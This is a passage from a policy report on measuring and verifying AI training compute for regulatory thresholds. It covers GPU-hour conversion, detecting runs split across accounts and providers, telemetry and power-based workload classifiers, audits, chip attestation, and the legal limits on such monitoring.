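| GPU-hours per customer | depends on the conversion | 6,109 by SMs, 7,200 by chips, 50,400 by devices | not set |
| Proposed US identity checks, for a foreign customer | one customer | not applicable | none |

The customer's use would not trigger the laws on training. Even if the customer ran at the full dense 16-bit peak all month, it would reach only 2.2 × 10²² FLOP, less than a four-hundredth of the EU threshold. All of that computation would also have to go into one model, but ten H100s normally occupy at least two servers, and Flex-MIG's method joins partitions only within a single server.

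The export rule doesn't apply at this size either, however the data centre treats partitions. Even if the data centre wrongly gave all 70 devices the TPP of a whole H100, the total would be 1.1 million, or 9% of the threshold. The same mistake would matter under the draft treaty, because 70 H100-equivalents are over the limit and ten are not. It would also give the customer about eight times as many GPU-hours as a count based on SMs, enough to put the customer over a 10,000-hour threshold that the SM count would not reach.

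If the provider moved the 70 partitions to 70 different H100s, the customer would still have 1,120 SMs and 6,109 accelerator-hours. But the number of chips it uses would rise from ten to 70, and its TPP under the whole-chip method, correctly calculated, would rise from 158,000 to 1.1 million.

The draft treaty's lower training limit of 10²² FLOP, which the table omits, is the only numerical limit in the table's rules and proposals that this customer might approach by actually training a model. The 70 partitions would take 41 days to reach it at 34% utilisation but would pass it within the month at 46%. Whether the run needed monitoring would therefore depend on a utilisation figure that the provider may not be able to measure.

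## How can use split across instances, accounts and providers be counted as one training run?

The customer with 70 partitions had a single account, so one bill covered its whole month. A developer of a large model may have several accounts, rent from more than one provider and run several projects at once. To estimate one model's training compute from such records, someone has to do two things:

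1. Decide which hours were training.
2. Join the hours that served the same model.

The first task is *workload classification*, which means judging from outside whether a job is training, inference (running a finished model) or something other than AI. A *job*, or workload, is one task that a customer runs on a set of machines. Researchers have tested software that classifies jobs well in the laboratory. The second task depends much more on who the customer is and what it discloses.

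### Why the customer's total isn't enough

A provider can skip both tasks and use the customer's total as an upper bound on any one run, but this bound may be far too high. Egan and Heim suggest in a 2023 footnote that a developer's total use could be two to four times the compute of the training run, because developers refine a model repeatedly. They give no data for this range.

If the range is right, a customer total of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP implies a training run of between 7.5 × 10²⁴ and 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which could be on either side of the EU threshold. The total would have to exceed 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the low end of the range to be over the threshold.

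Counting each job separately has the opposite problem, because an ordinary training run can span many jobs. Meta's paper on Llama 3 reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training, about one every three hours. If a provider's system gave each restart a new job number, that one run would look like hundreds of small ones. A developer may also split a run by turning to a second provider when the first has no chips left.

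### Compute structuring

*Compute structuring* is dividing or altering workloads so that each falls below a compute threshold. The name comes from banking. US banks must report transactions above $10,000 in a day, and Egan and Heim describe how some customers responded by splitting their transactions across accounts or days. US law now treats this as an offence in itself. As an example for compute, Ansari cites a RAND model in which the training of BLOOM, at 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, appears as 58 instances of 10²² FLOP.

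Structuring doesn't change a developer's duties under the EU AI Act or California's SB 53. Both laws total the operations used for each model, so 58 pieces of one run still count as one run, and a developer that reported them separately would be reporting falsely. Structuring does change the evidence available to a provider or regulator for checking the report. A threshold on GPU-hours per customer would be more vulnerable, because splitting the run could change the legal count unless the rule specified which accounts to combine.

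*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on what newer training methods mean for regulation, concludes that these methods make it significantly more feasible to divide a run between providers, but leaves open how likely developers are to do so. It also concludes that work on identity checks and workload monitoring is moving too slowly to reduce the risk.

### A method for joining jobs

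Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a method that relies mostly on records that providers already keep. They make five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can run the largest training jobs.
- Providers record each job's hardware, duration, network traffic and energy use.
- Providers check who their customers are.
- Providers share key facts about large jobs with each other or with a central body, using customer codes instead of names.
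- Developers want to finish training within about 18 months. A typical run takes about 100 days.

Given the last assumption, Seferis and Fist count it as success if a hidden run would take three years or more, by which time other developers would have overtaken the model. They consider it infeasible to make hidden runs impossible.

In the first stage, the provider classifies each job. If the customer declares that the job is training, the provider accepts that. Otherwise it compares three figures with cut-offs:

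- *total operations*, calculated from the hardware and the hours
- *rate*, which is total operations divided by the job's duration
- *bandwidth*, the speed of the connections between servers

A job that reaches all three cut-offs is "training", a job that reaches one or two is "potentially training", and a job that reaches none is "non-training". The totals are theoretical, so the provider doesn't need to know utilisation. This suits pass-through and bare-metal rentals, where the provider knows much more about how long the GPUs were rented than about what they were doing. For a job on partitions, the provider would first convert the hours to whole-GPU hours, using each partition's share of the GPU's streaming multiprocessors (SMs).

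In the second stage, the provider takes all of one customer's jobs that may have been training and looks for combinations:

1. It adds up jobs that ran one after another, since the second may have continued from the model that the first produced.
2. It adds up jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, since they may have been training copies of one model.
3. It adds up combinations of the two kinds.

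If any combination reaches the legal threshold in total operations, or the cut-off for rate, the provider marks the customer for inspection.

Seferis and Fist would set the cut-off for exchanged data by multiplying the size of a large model by the number of updates in its training, then reducing the result by a few orders of magnitude to be safe. For a model with 405 billion 16-bit parameters, each update is about 810 gigabytes, so a hypothetical 500,000 updates would total 405 million gigabytes. Dividing that by 1,000 gives a cut-off of 405,000 gigabytes, or 4,500 gigabytes a day over a 90-day run.

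A provider would have to fill in some details before using the method. The pseudocode takes only running or waiting jobs as input, but the provider also needs records of finished jobs to add up successive ones. Checking every combination of jobs would also be slow, because 30 jobs can be combined in over a billion ways. The provider could instead use a standard scheduling algorithm to find the largest total among jobs that don't overlap.

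### Two jobs in a row

Suppose that the legal threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and the first-stage cut-off is 10²⁴, the values that Seferis and Fist use as an example. A customer runs two jobs on 20,000 H100s, one after the other, and doesn't declare either as training:

| | First job | Second job | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 35 days | 30 days | 65 days |
| FLOP at peak speed | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | 5.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
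| FLOP at 40% utilisation | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 × 10²⁵ |

Each job is below the legal threshold but above the first cut-off, so both go into the second stage. Their combined total at peak speed is over 10²⁶, and the provider marks the customer for inspection.

This doesn't mean the customer trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the two jobs together performed less than half of that. Two jobs that are each below a threshold at peak speed can cross it together only if their average utilisation is over 50%, which is high for a large run. The customer may also have trained two unrelated models. An inspector could ask whether the second job loaded files that the first one saved, or ask the developer for each model's architecture and token count.

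The customer's rate of computation would also draw the provider's attention before the total did. Seferis and Fist want a rate cut-off so low that training a frontier model below it would take at least three to four years. For 10²⁶ FLOP in three years, the cut-off is about 1.06 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the peak speed of some 1,070 H100s. The first job in the example ran on 20,000, so the provider would have flagged this customer on the first day, without adding anything up.

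The same is true of any set of successive jobs that reaches 10²⁶ FLOP within three years, because the set's average rate must be at least the cut-off. Adding up jobs still matters when several run at the same time, since each may be slower than the cut-off. The totals can also help an inspector decide which customers to look at first. But much of this method amounts to the simple rule of inspecting anyone with more than about a thousand H100s.

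That cut-off is close to the 758 H100s in the new US rule on remote access. For the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the same calculation gives only about 107 H100s, which many companies rent for ordinary work. Seferis and Fist accept unnecessary inspections in order to miss fewer training runs, and expect the burden to be small because few companies can pay for frontier training. But many more can pay for a thousand H100s. The start-up INF Tech, for example, reportedly had access to 2,300 newer chips.

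### How strong is the case for the method?

Seferis and Fist argue from their assumptions and don't test the method on a provider's records, so they have no figures for how many training runs it would find or how many customers it would wrongly flag.

Seferis and Fist argue that a customer who disguises a job can only add activity, never reduce the computation that training needs. This is convincing for total operations, because training a model of a given size on a given number of tokens requires a certain amount of arithmetic. It is less convincing for network traffic, because training methods differ in how much data they exchange. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method would fail if parts of a run could train almost independently. They considered this unproven at large scale because the experiments they cite used models of up to a billion parameters and only four servers. Ansari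 takes the risk more seriously and warns that large runs could become much harder to detect physically within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling.

The method also misses any job below all three first-stage cut-offs, because providers only add up jobs that reach the second stage. A cut-off of 10²⁴ FLOP corresponds to about 281,000 H100-hours at peak speed and is meant for a legal threshold a hundred times higher. It would be too high for the draft treaty's monitoring limit of 10²² FLOP. A lower cut-off would bring in more jobs, including more innocent ones.

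### Recognising training from telemetry

A provider with readings from the GPUs can classify jobs more precisely than by size and speed. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier on nine NVML readings, taken once a second:

- GPU utilisation and memory utilisation
- the amount of memory in use
- power and temperature
- the clock speeds of the SMs and the memory
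- data sent and received over PCIe

None of these readings contains the customer's code, data or model. Rahman and Tajdari collected them from 1,404 runs on nine types of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Training accounted for 867 runs and inference for 352. The other 185 included scientific calculations, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle GPUs. The classifier is a *random forest*, a set of decision trees that vote on the answer. It has 400 trees and classifies 30 seconds of readings at a time.

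The classifier was right 98.2% of the time on runs it had not been trained on. It identified 98.9% of the training and wrongly labelled 3.1% of the other work as training. Shortening the window to five seconds hardly changed the accuracy. The researchers also trained the classifier on eight of the nine GPU models and tested it on the ninth, leaving out each model in turn, and accuracy was still above 99%. When they disguised training, the classifier did less well on kinds of disguise that were new to it, but retraining it on such examples improved its performance.

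How useful a 3.1% error rate is depends on how much of the provider's business is training. In the experiment, over 60% of the runs were. Suppose that a provider classifies 10,000 GPU-hours with the same error rates:

| Share that is really training | Training hours found | Other hours labelled as training | Share of labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 989 | 275 | 22% |
| 1% | 99 | 303 | 75% |

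A provider can reduce the errors by combining many windows from the same job, since a month-long run has tens of thousands of them. But these windows resemble each other, so if the classifier misclassifies one kind of scientific calculation, it may do so all month.

The experiments were also small. All 1,404 runs took about 117 GPU-hours, or five GPU-minutes each on average, and none used more than eight GPUs. The largest models the researchers trained had about 70 billion parameters. Large training runs may be easier to recognise, because Rahman and Tajdari found that training on several GPUs left clearer traces than training on one. They haven't tested this on thousands of GPUs.

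A bigger obstacle is getting the readings. Rahman and Tajdari assume a cloud customer who controls its own programs but not the host's operating system. This assumption fits containers on a server that the provider runs. On bare metal and under pass-through, the customer controls the driver, so the provider may have no readings or may have to allow for forged ones. Google's out-of-band readings include only some of the nine readings, and a partitioned GPU has one power reading for all its tenants.

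Whole-building power meters don't rely on the customer's software. Ansari found no published error rate for this approach, but *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) has since provided a first estimate. Its method uses at least two readings a second to look for the rhythm that repeated training steps produce in a facility's power draw. On simulated data, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1% on inference. In a cloud data centre, though, a building's meter can show only that somebody is training a model, and the provider would still have to work out which tenant it is.

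Even perfect classification of GPU use as training or inference would not show how many models were trained. A GPU that spent 30 days on training could have trained one model or twenty. A provider that excluded all inference from its count would also leave out the generation of private synthetic data, which the European Commission includes in a model's cumulative compute.

### Job, account, owner or model?

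The result depends heavily on which hours the provider or regulator joins. Consider a hypothetical developer that rents 15 million H100-hours. The parent company has two accounts with one provider. It uses 4 million hours on the first account to train a new model and 2 million for experiments, and the second account spends 4 million hours running an older chatbot. Because the first provider has no more chips free, a subsidiary rents 5 million hours from a second provider and continues training the new model there. At 40% utilisation, the totals are:

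| What is joined | H100-hours | FLOP | Over 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest job | 5 million | 7.1 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Largest account | 6 million | 8.5 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Both accounts with the first provider | 10 million | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Everything under the same owner | 15 million | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Everything that trained the new model | 9 million | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

*Jobs* and *accounts* are the easiest units for a provider because its systems already use them, but here counting by either one misses a model that is over the EU threshold. Combining the first provider's two accounts correctly puts the model over the threshold, but only by coincidence, because that total includes the chatbot and leaves out the subsidiary's training.

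Counting by account can also combine the work of many developers, because some companies rent GPUs in bulk and sublet them. Egan and Heim therefore want providers to ask large customers about anyone they sublet to.

The *beneficial owner*, the person who ultimately owns or controls a company, is a better basis for an upper bound. Egan and Heim use a US definition that covers anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or has at least 25% of it. Adding up all the hours under one owner includes the subsidiary in the example. It can also combine companies that have no part in each other's models, such as two start-ups in which the same investor has a 25% stake. A regulator could use the owner's total to rule out a large run, but shouldn't treat it as an estimate of a run's size.

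Only the *model* matches the unit used in the EU and Californian laws, but no provider records use by model, so the developer has to list the jobs that contributed to it. *flop around and find out llm training workload size*, a forum post about estimating training compute, notes that today's thresholds already depend entirely on developers' own reports. Providers could at least check the jobs on the list. In the example, the developer would name one job with each provider, and each provider could confirm the hours for its job.

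### Identity checks and sharing between providers

A provider has to know its customers to link accounts that share an owner. Egan and Heim would require this of any provider whose services can exceed a compute threshold. The provider would collect the customer's proof of incorporation, the names of its directors and owners, and a unique number such as a tax number, then check them against government registers. It would also be responsible for noticing when one company poses as several customers. Shell companies make this harder, so Egan and Heim suggest that a government team could investigate and make spot checks itself. This is realistic partly because few companies rent that much compute.

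They also propose warnings when a customer reaches, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, so that the checks are finished before the customer crosses it. On H100s at their dense 16-bit peak, 10²⁵ FLOP takes 2.8 million GPU-hours, so the warnings would come at 1.4 million and 2.2 million GPU-hours. A provider should add up the use of all accounts it knows to be related before applying these levels, or each account may stay below the first warning.

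Identity checks at one provider can't show what the same customer rents elsewhere. In the example above, neither provider supplies all 9 million training hours. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, a provider might get some clues from how much data a cluster exchanges and which internet addresses it communicates with, but detection is difficult unless providers share information.

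US antitrust law may restrict what competing providers can tell each other about their customers. Egan and Heim recommend that the antitrust authorities publish guidance on this, or that Congress pass a law protecting such exchanges. They see a hopeful precedent in a statement by the US antitrust authorities that a well-designed scheme for sharing information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

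Providers could also share less data by using *private set intersection*, a cryptographic technique that Egan and Heim mention. It lets two companies find out which customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. They could then compare hours for those customers only. Seferis and Fist instead suggest sending reports to a central body under coded identifiers.

Both approaches work only if every provider uses the same identifier for the same company. If one provider records the parent's tax number and another the subsidiary's, the records won't match, and if each provider invents its own codes, the central body can't add up the reports. Providers would therefore need a common rule for identifying the owner before they encrypted or coded anything. This matters particularly for Seferis and Fist's method, because its second stage processes one customer code's jobs at a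 time and doesn't detect when two codes belong to the same developer.

The United States would have to build such a system almost from scratch. According to CNAS (2026), a security policy think tank, cloud providers had no binding duty as of June 2026 to verify their customers or share the results with the government. CNAS thinks providers probably collect some information anyway, especially about large customers, but considers this no substitute for a structured system of checks and reports.

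### Registering clusters

All these methods start from a customer's use, and they miss any provider that keeps no records or doesn't take part. A regulator can also start from the hardware. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a modelling study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Rahman (2026) concludes that training spread over many locations could exceed existing compute thresholds even if no single site were large enough to fall under proposed registration rules. Rahman recommends requiring registration of clusters above a limit on computing throughput, accelerator memory or both.

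Throughput limits how fast a cluster can train, and memory limits how large a model it can hold. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents covers only throughput. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* adds a memory limit, and argues that a secret run would then need far more financial manipulation and secrecy, making it easier to detect. The paper also relies on governments locating most existing chips at the start and on rewards and protection for whistleblowers.

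For rented chips, the data centre's operator would normally register the whole site, and the regulator could use the register to see which providers should be supplying customer records. If no reports came from a registered site with 20,000 H100s, the regulator would know that up to 14.4 million accelerator-hours a month were missing from its totals.

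## Can an outsider check a provider's figure without seeing the customer's work?

A regulator can use a register of sites to find providers that have failed to report, but not to check whether the others reported honestly. The provider writes its own allocation logs, and either the provider or the customer controls the software that reads the GPU's counters. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that anyone with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress those counters. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that an operator could also record the readings from permitted work and replay them while the GPU does something else. Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on compute figures that companies report themselves, and that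 none has an independent technical way to check them.

How far an auditor can trust a provider's allocation log depends on who might be lying. If a customer is trying to deceive an honest provider, the log is good evidence, because the customer can hardly alter it. If the provider is helping the customer, or is training the model itself, the log is only the provider's unverified claim. The auditor then has to compare it with something harder for the provider to change, such as the number of chips in the building.

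### Comparing the log with the chips

Suppose that a provider has 1,000 H100s on one site. Over a 30-day month they can supply 720,000 accelerator-hours and no more. The provider reports 450,000 hours of whole-GPU rental, 1.75 million hours of the smallest partition (1g.10gb) and 40,000 hours of repairs. The auditor could convert the partition-hours in two ways:

| | By share of SMs | By places on the chip |
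|---|---|---|
| Whole GPUs | 450,000 | 450,000 |
| 1.75 million partition-hours | 212,000 | 250,000 |
| Repairs | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | 702,000 | 740,000 |
| Physically available | 720,000 | 720,000 |

Only seven of these partitions fit on an H100, so the reported 1.75 million partition-hours take up at least 250,000 hours on physical chips. That is 20,000 hours more than the GPUs in the provider's inventory could supply. Either the provider has overcounted, or at least 28 GPUs are missing from the inventory. The report looks possible if each partition is counted by its share of the chip's SMs instead.

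If the provider rents out partitions of several sizes, the auditor should add up compute slices and memory slices separately, since either can run out first. If the log lists chips individually, the auditor can also run the test on each chip. This would catch a GPU logged as having nine small partitions at the same time, even when the site's total looks plausible.

These tests catch only totals that are too high, so they would miss a provider that hides a customer by leaving hours out. Because the missing hours look like idle time, the auditor has to check whether the GPUs that appear idle really were.

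### Power, invoices and inventory

A power meter can help an auditor check the figure. Suppose the same provider lists 700 GPUs as busy and 300 as idle, and that, in round numbers, a busy GPU draws 600 watts and an idle one 100. Together they should draw 450 kilowatts. If all 1,000 are in fact busy, they draw 600 kilowatts, a difference that is easy to detect. But if the auditor can predict the draw only to within 10%, the provider could run about 90 of the GPUs it lists as idle without an obvious discrepancy.

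The auditor can also look for missing hours by comparing invoices with the log. If a customer paid for 50,000 GPU-hours that aren't in the log, the payment should still be in the provider's accounts. This doesn't work when the provider trains its own model or lends chips to an affiliate without charging for them. The auditor can also check that the reported FLOP don't imply a utilisation above 100%.

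All these comparisons depend on a correct inventory. For on-site inspections, Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking the serial numbers of a random sample of chips against official records. The sample needn't be large. If 5% of the chips are fakes, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. The official records are a weaker part of this check, because US export filings show how many chips a company has received over time, not how many it has now.

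Inspectors also have to check that the hardware works. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly conspired to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for machines that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection.

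In that case the chips were missing. An auditor of training compute has to worry more about chips that aren't on the provider's list, and looking up the serial numbers on that list won't reveal them. The inspector should also start from the racks and check that every machine is on the list.

### Audits of what each customer received

The *compute provisioning audit* that Avellar and Grunewald propose would turn such records into a regular report. It has four steps:

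1. The cloud provider collects its allocation logs and its billing or usage records for each customer, along with readings of utilisation or power where it has them.
2. It converts each customer's hours into FLOP, using the same formula as Heim and colleagues.
3. It adds up each customer's jobs and compares the total with the accelerator-hours it billed.
4. It sends the totals and supporting records to BIS or to accredited auditors twice a year.

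If the provider can't measure utilisation, it may assume a default value or infer the FLOP from power consumption. With these methods, providers can still report pass-through and bare-metal rentals, but two providers could report different FLOP for identical use. The auditor should therefore ask for the hours, the chip types and the method along with each FLOP figure.

Avellar and Grunewald rate these audits "medium" for effectiveness, which means the audits provide meaningful assurance but a sophisticated actor could evade them. They rate the access required as "relatively invasive", their middle category, which covers limited or remote access to a company's facilities or systems. They based both ratings on their own judgement, not on tests. They also suggest limiting the audits to large customers in places with a high risk of prohibited use.

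"Medium" seems fair if the provider only makes mistakes, but generous if it lies. The provider performs all four steps itself, and the third step only compares two of its own records, so the audit would miss a rental that is absent from both. The proposal would be stronger if the auditor also compared the total with the site's inventory and power use, as in the example above. Reporting is also slow. A 90-day training run that starts in January might not appear in a report until July, so the audit could verify a developer's declaration but couldn't warn anyone before the run ended.

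The independent auditors would also be new, as BIS has no accreditation scheme for them. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of their methods rely to some degree on trusting the companies that supply the documents.

### What a chip can sign today

*Attestation* gives an auditor evidence of a chip's identity that doesn't depend on a sticker or a spreadsheet. A modern AI chip contains a unique secret cryptographic key. The auditor sends the chip a new random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the auditor checks the signature using public information from the manufacturer. A correct reply shows that a chip with that key has just answered. A replica server couldn't produce the signature without the key, and a recording of an earlier reply would fail because the random number changes every time.

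The reply can also include a cryptographic fingerprint of the chip's firmware (its built-in control software), which the auditor compares with those of approved versions. The time the reply takes roughly indicates where the chip is, because signals can't travel faster than light. According to Avellar and Grunewald, researchers have built a rudimentary version of this location check for H100s, and NVIDIA is developing its own. An operator may be able to distort the result by delaying replies or using unusually fast connections.

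For reconciliation, attestation would help most with checking the inventory. An auditor could query all 1,000 chips for their identities and compare the responses with the provider's list. However, chips that the provider has switched off or disconnected wouldn't respond, and the auditor can't query a chip it doesn't know about.

None of this proves how much work a chip has done. An H100 that trained a model all month could give the same proof of identity and firmware as one that sat idle. Monfared and colleagues likewise note that MIG and attestation tools in general help to isolate and identify workloads but don't show how customers use the resources.

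Individual partitions are harder to verify. The key that Avellar and Grunewald describe belongs to the device, so its signature identifies the whole H100, not the customer with one-seventh of it. To support metering, a signed statement would have to name the partition, its number of SMs, and when it was created and destroyed. A regulator shouldn't assume that a chip can provide this unless the vendor confirms it for that product and driver version. Without such a statement, attestation can confirm that the chip exists, but the auditor has to rely on the provider's log for how it was partitioned. If the provider reports a whole H100 as a 1g.10gb partition, the customer's ceiling will be about eight times too low. Counting the whole chip avoids that error but gives a much looser bound.

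### Meters that the host can't rewrite

A chip could in principle sign its activity readings as well as its identity. The host could still withhold readings, but it could not alter them undetected, and a fresh random number in each request would prevent it from replaying old ones. Gargiulo and Kulp recommend research on such authenticated telemetry, along with a tamper-resistant path from the counter to the signature, because signing a false reading does not make it accurate.

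Ansari compares several designs for a meter on the chip. The cheapest would reuse the counters that H100s already have, but these are for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined adversary. Another design would spread up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each of which would deduct the chip's work from a licensed allowance. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up less than 1% of an H100's 80 billion. A third design would put the chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a separate processor that watches its instructions and data transfers.

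Ansari suggests reusing existing counters for domestic regulation, where providers cooperate, and developing the enclosed processor for situations that need more assurance. Neither the security blocks nor the enclosed processor is close to use. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that the chips would take another four years to spread widely enough.

A reliable FLOP counter would remove most of the uncertainty about utilisation, peak speed and number format. The developer would still have to show which operations went into one model, and a partitioned chip would need a separate count for each partition.

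### Timing a puzzle

Monfared and colleagues looked for evidence an outsider could gather without trusting the host or the GPU. In their method, the outsider sends the GPU a puzzle and times the answer, which comes late if the GPU is busy with something else.

Different work slows different parts of the chip, so the tests used several kinds of puzzle. On a T4, running a language model at the same time delayed puzzles that involve searching for a number with a particular cryptographic property. The time to solve these varies a lot by chance, so the outsider needs many answers to notice a change. Puzzles whose steps the GPU must do in order gave steadier times. On an H100, the puzzles were large matrix multiplications, which compete with AI models for the tensor cores, and larger language models caused longer delays.

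Their memory test may be the most practical. The outsider puts 60 gigabytes of random data in an H100's memory and, at unpredictable moments, asks for a calculation that needs the data. If the operator has moved the data to the server's main memory to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection. In 550 tests, this added more than 350 milliseconds. When the researchers ran a 72-billion-parameter model alongside the test, the model pushed part of the data out of the GPU's memory, and the resulting delay revealed that the model was running.

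The continuous puzzles used extra power and slowed legitimate work. The memory test hardly affected speed, but a customer who has paid for an 80-gigabyte GPU won't want to give up 60 gigabytes of it. The test looks better suited to GPUs that the provider lists as idle, since nobody needs their memory. It could help close the gap that reconciliation leaves, although a small job might fit in the remaining memory.

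Monfared and colleagues didn't set formal thresholds or measure how often their tests would give false alarms or miss hidden work. They describe the results as indicators of use, not proof. A late answer shows that something interfered with the puzzle, but it doesn't give a number of operations.

### A probe on the power cable

An auditor can also measure the GPU from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, including an idle GPU. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that weren't in its training data.

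Training stands out mainly because power dips briefly when the software updates the model's parameters, a step that depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic. An operator who wants to hide training therefore has to disguise these updates. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28–69% across the models. A classifier trained on three of the disguises and tested on the fourth caught at least 99% of the training in three of the four cases.

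The remaining disguise mixed inference with occasional LoRA fine-tuning, which updates a small set of added parameters. The classifier detected it only 48–88% of the time. A separate rule based on the dip raised this to at least 98%.

Unlike a software counter, the probe belongs to the auditor, and the operator can falsify its readings only by changing what the GPU does. But somebody has to install it and protect it from tampering, and Gargiulo and Kulp think the regulator would probably need to monitor the site continuously. The probe identifies the type of work but not the amount. Like the board's own power reading, it can't separate the customers on a partitioned GPU.

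### Checking the work against a declaration

An auditor who knows what the GPU is supposed to be doing can look for departures from that, without having to recognise every kind of training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current of an H200 while it was idle or answering prompts, then built a detector that flags anything else. Although it was built without any examples of training, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. In a test with 188 short bursts of training hidden among inference, it detected every burst, with a median delay of three seconds.

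The method depends on a reference recording that contains no undeclared work. Kimpson mixed 90 seconds of training (18 windows) into the 28 minutes of declared work used to set the detector's alarm level. The detector then missed the hardest hidden run completely, with no sign that anything was wrong. It still caught ordinary, undisguised training, so testing it with that didn't reveal the problem either. Auditors would therefore have to watch the recording being made and test the detector with work that closely resembles what a cheater might run.

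False alarms could also become a burden. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, nearly all of it idle time. At the same rate, 10,000 GPUs would produce over 1,100 false alarms an hour, though an auditor could choose to investigate only those that affected many GPUs at once. A true alarm means only that the GPU did something its operator hadn't declared, which could be a physics simulation rather than AI work.

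Kimpson used one GPU and a model with 168 million parameters. The method is poorly suited to ordinary cloud rental, because customers run whatever they like and the detector needs a reference for every permitted workload. It fits better where an agreement obliges the operator to declare everything it runs, for example at a data centre that may only run finished models.

### A public collection of labelled readings

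These experiments cover one or a few GPUs, so their error rates may not hold for a cluster of thousands. A 2026 proposal would address this with a public observatory, in which publicly funded computing centres would publish GPU telemetry labelled as training, inference or non-AI work. Researchers would use the data to build detection methods and try to defeat them. Public projects that build open models have large clusters and labels they can share. Individual researchers lack such clusters, and leading AI companies probably wouldn't share their labels. The suggested starting point is Alps, a Swiss system with over 10,000 NVIDIA GH200 chips, on which researchers trained the open model Apertus.

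The observatory would start with ordinary counters because they already exist, and might later add power probes, network measurements and attestation. The researcher who proposed it accepts that operators can forge the counters and that a voluntary scheme would mostly reveal the activity of organisations nobody is worried about. A company might also join to look cooperative while avoiding real verification. The proposal is therefore best judged as a way to measure error rates on large, honest workloads. It would be more useful for metering rented GPUs if the centres also published partition layouts and each job's true operation count, so that others could test the conversion from readings to FLOP.

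### Privacy and legal objections

Large cloud providers promise customers that their data is private, and let them encrypt it so that the provider can't read it. A reporting duty could put those promises at risk. In *Compute Monitoring*, a note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Lu (2025) argues that whether the US Constitution allows such a duty depends largely on what the provider has to report.

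The government can probably collect objective measures, such as the amount of processing power and the length of a training run, without violating the Fourth Amendment. The amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, but under the third-party doctrine, it generally doesn't cover information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine to the numbers a person dials, which the phone company records for its own business. Lu expects courts to treat records of purchased compute the same way.

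The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts are more lenient when a company only has to disclose facts that are uncontroversial and not too burdensome to report, and a log of hours and chips would probably qualify.

Lu sees much more difficulty in requiring providers to judge whether a customer's model could help with malicious activity, as the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024. That judgement is partly subjective, and the provider might have to inspect encrypted data to make it. Lu thinks forcing a provider to write software that breaks its own encryption would probably be compelled speech.

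Other legal scholars dispute parts of this view. Orin Kerr has argued that encryption doesn't create a constitutional right to privacy, because encrypting a text is like translating it into another language, which the Fourth Amendment has never protected. Critics reply that anyone can learn a language, but only someone with the key can read encrypted text. Some commentators argue that purely functional code isn't speech. Lu answers that a provider's encryption expresses its public commitment to privacy. Courts disagree about whether customers give up some protection by accepting a provider's terms of service.

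On this analysis, an audit of allocation logs and SM-hours has the strongest legal position. The legal status of power probes is less clear, because an objective reading can still reveal a lot. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals to recover the design and parameters of AI models. The Supreme Court has also treated thermal imaging of a house as a search, although Lu notes that the decision rested mainly on the special protection of the home.

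Auditors could collect less detail by taking fewer readings. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier worked almost as well with about 39,000 readings a second as with 10 million, but they didn't test how much of a model's design the less frequent readings would still reveal.

Even a customer's total GPU-hours can be commercially sensitive, since a competitor that sees a start-up's total rise suddenly may infer that the start-up is training a new model. An independent auditor could examine the logs and tell the regulator only whether a customer had passed a threshold. Lu similarly recommends technology that would let regulators learn whether a customer complies without receiving the underlying data, but warns that monitoring becomes less useful as regulators receive less information. For example, if each provider reported only yes or no, the regulator would miss a customer that stayed below the threshold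 at each of three providers but passed it in total.
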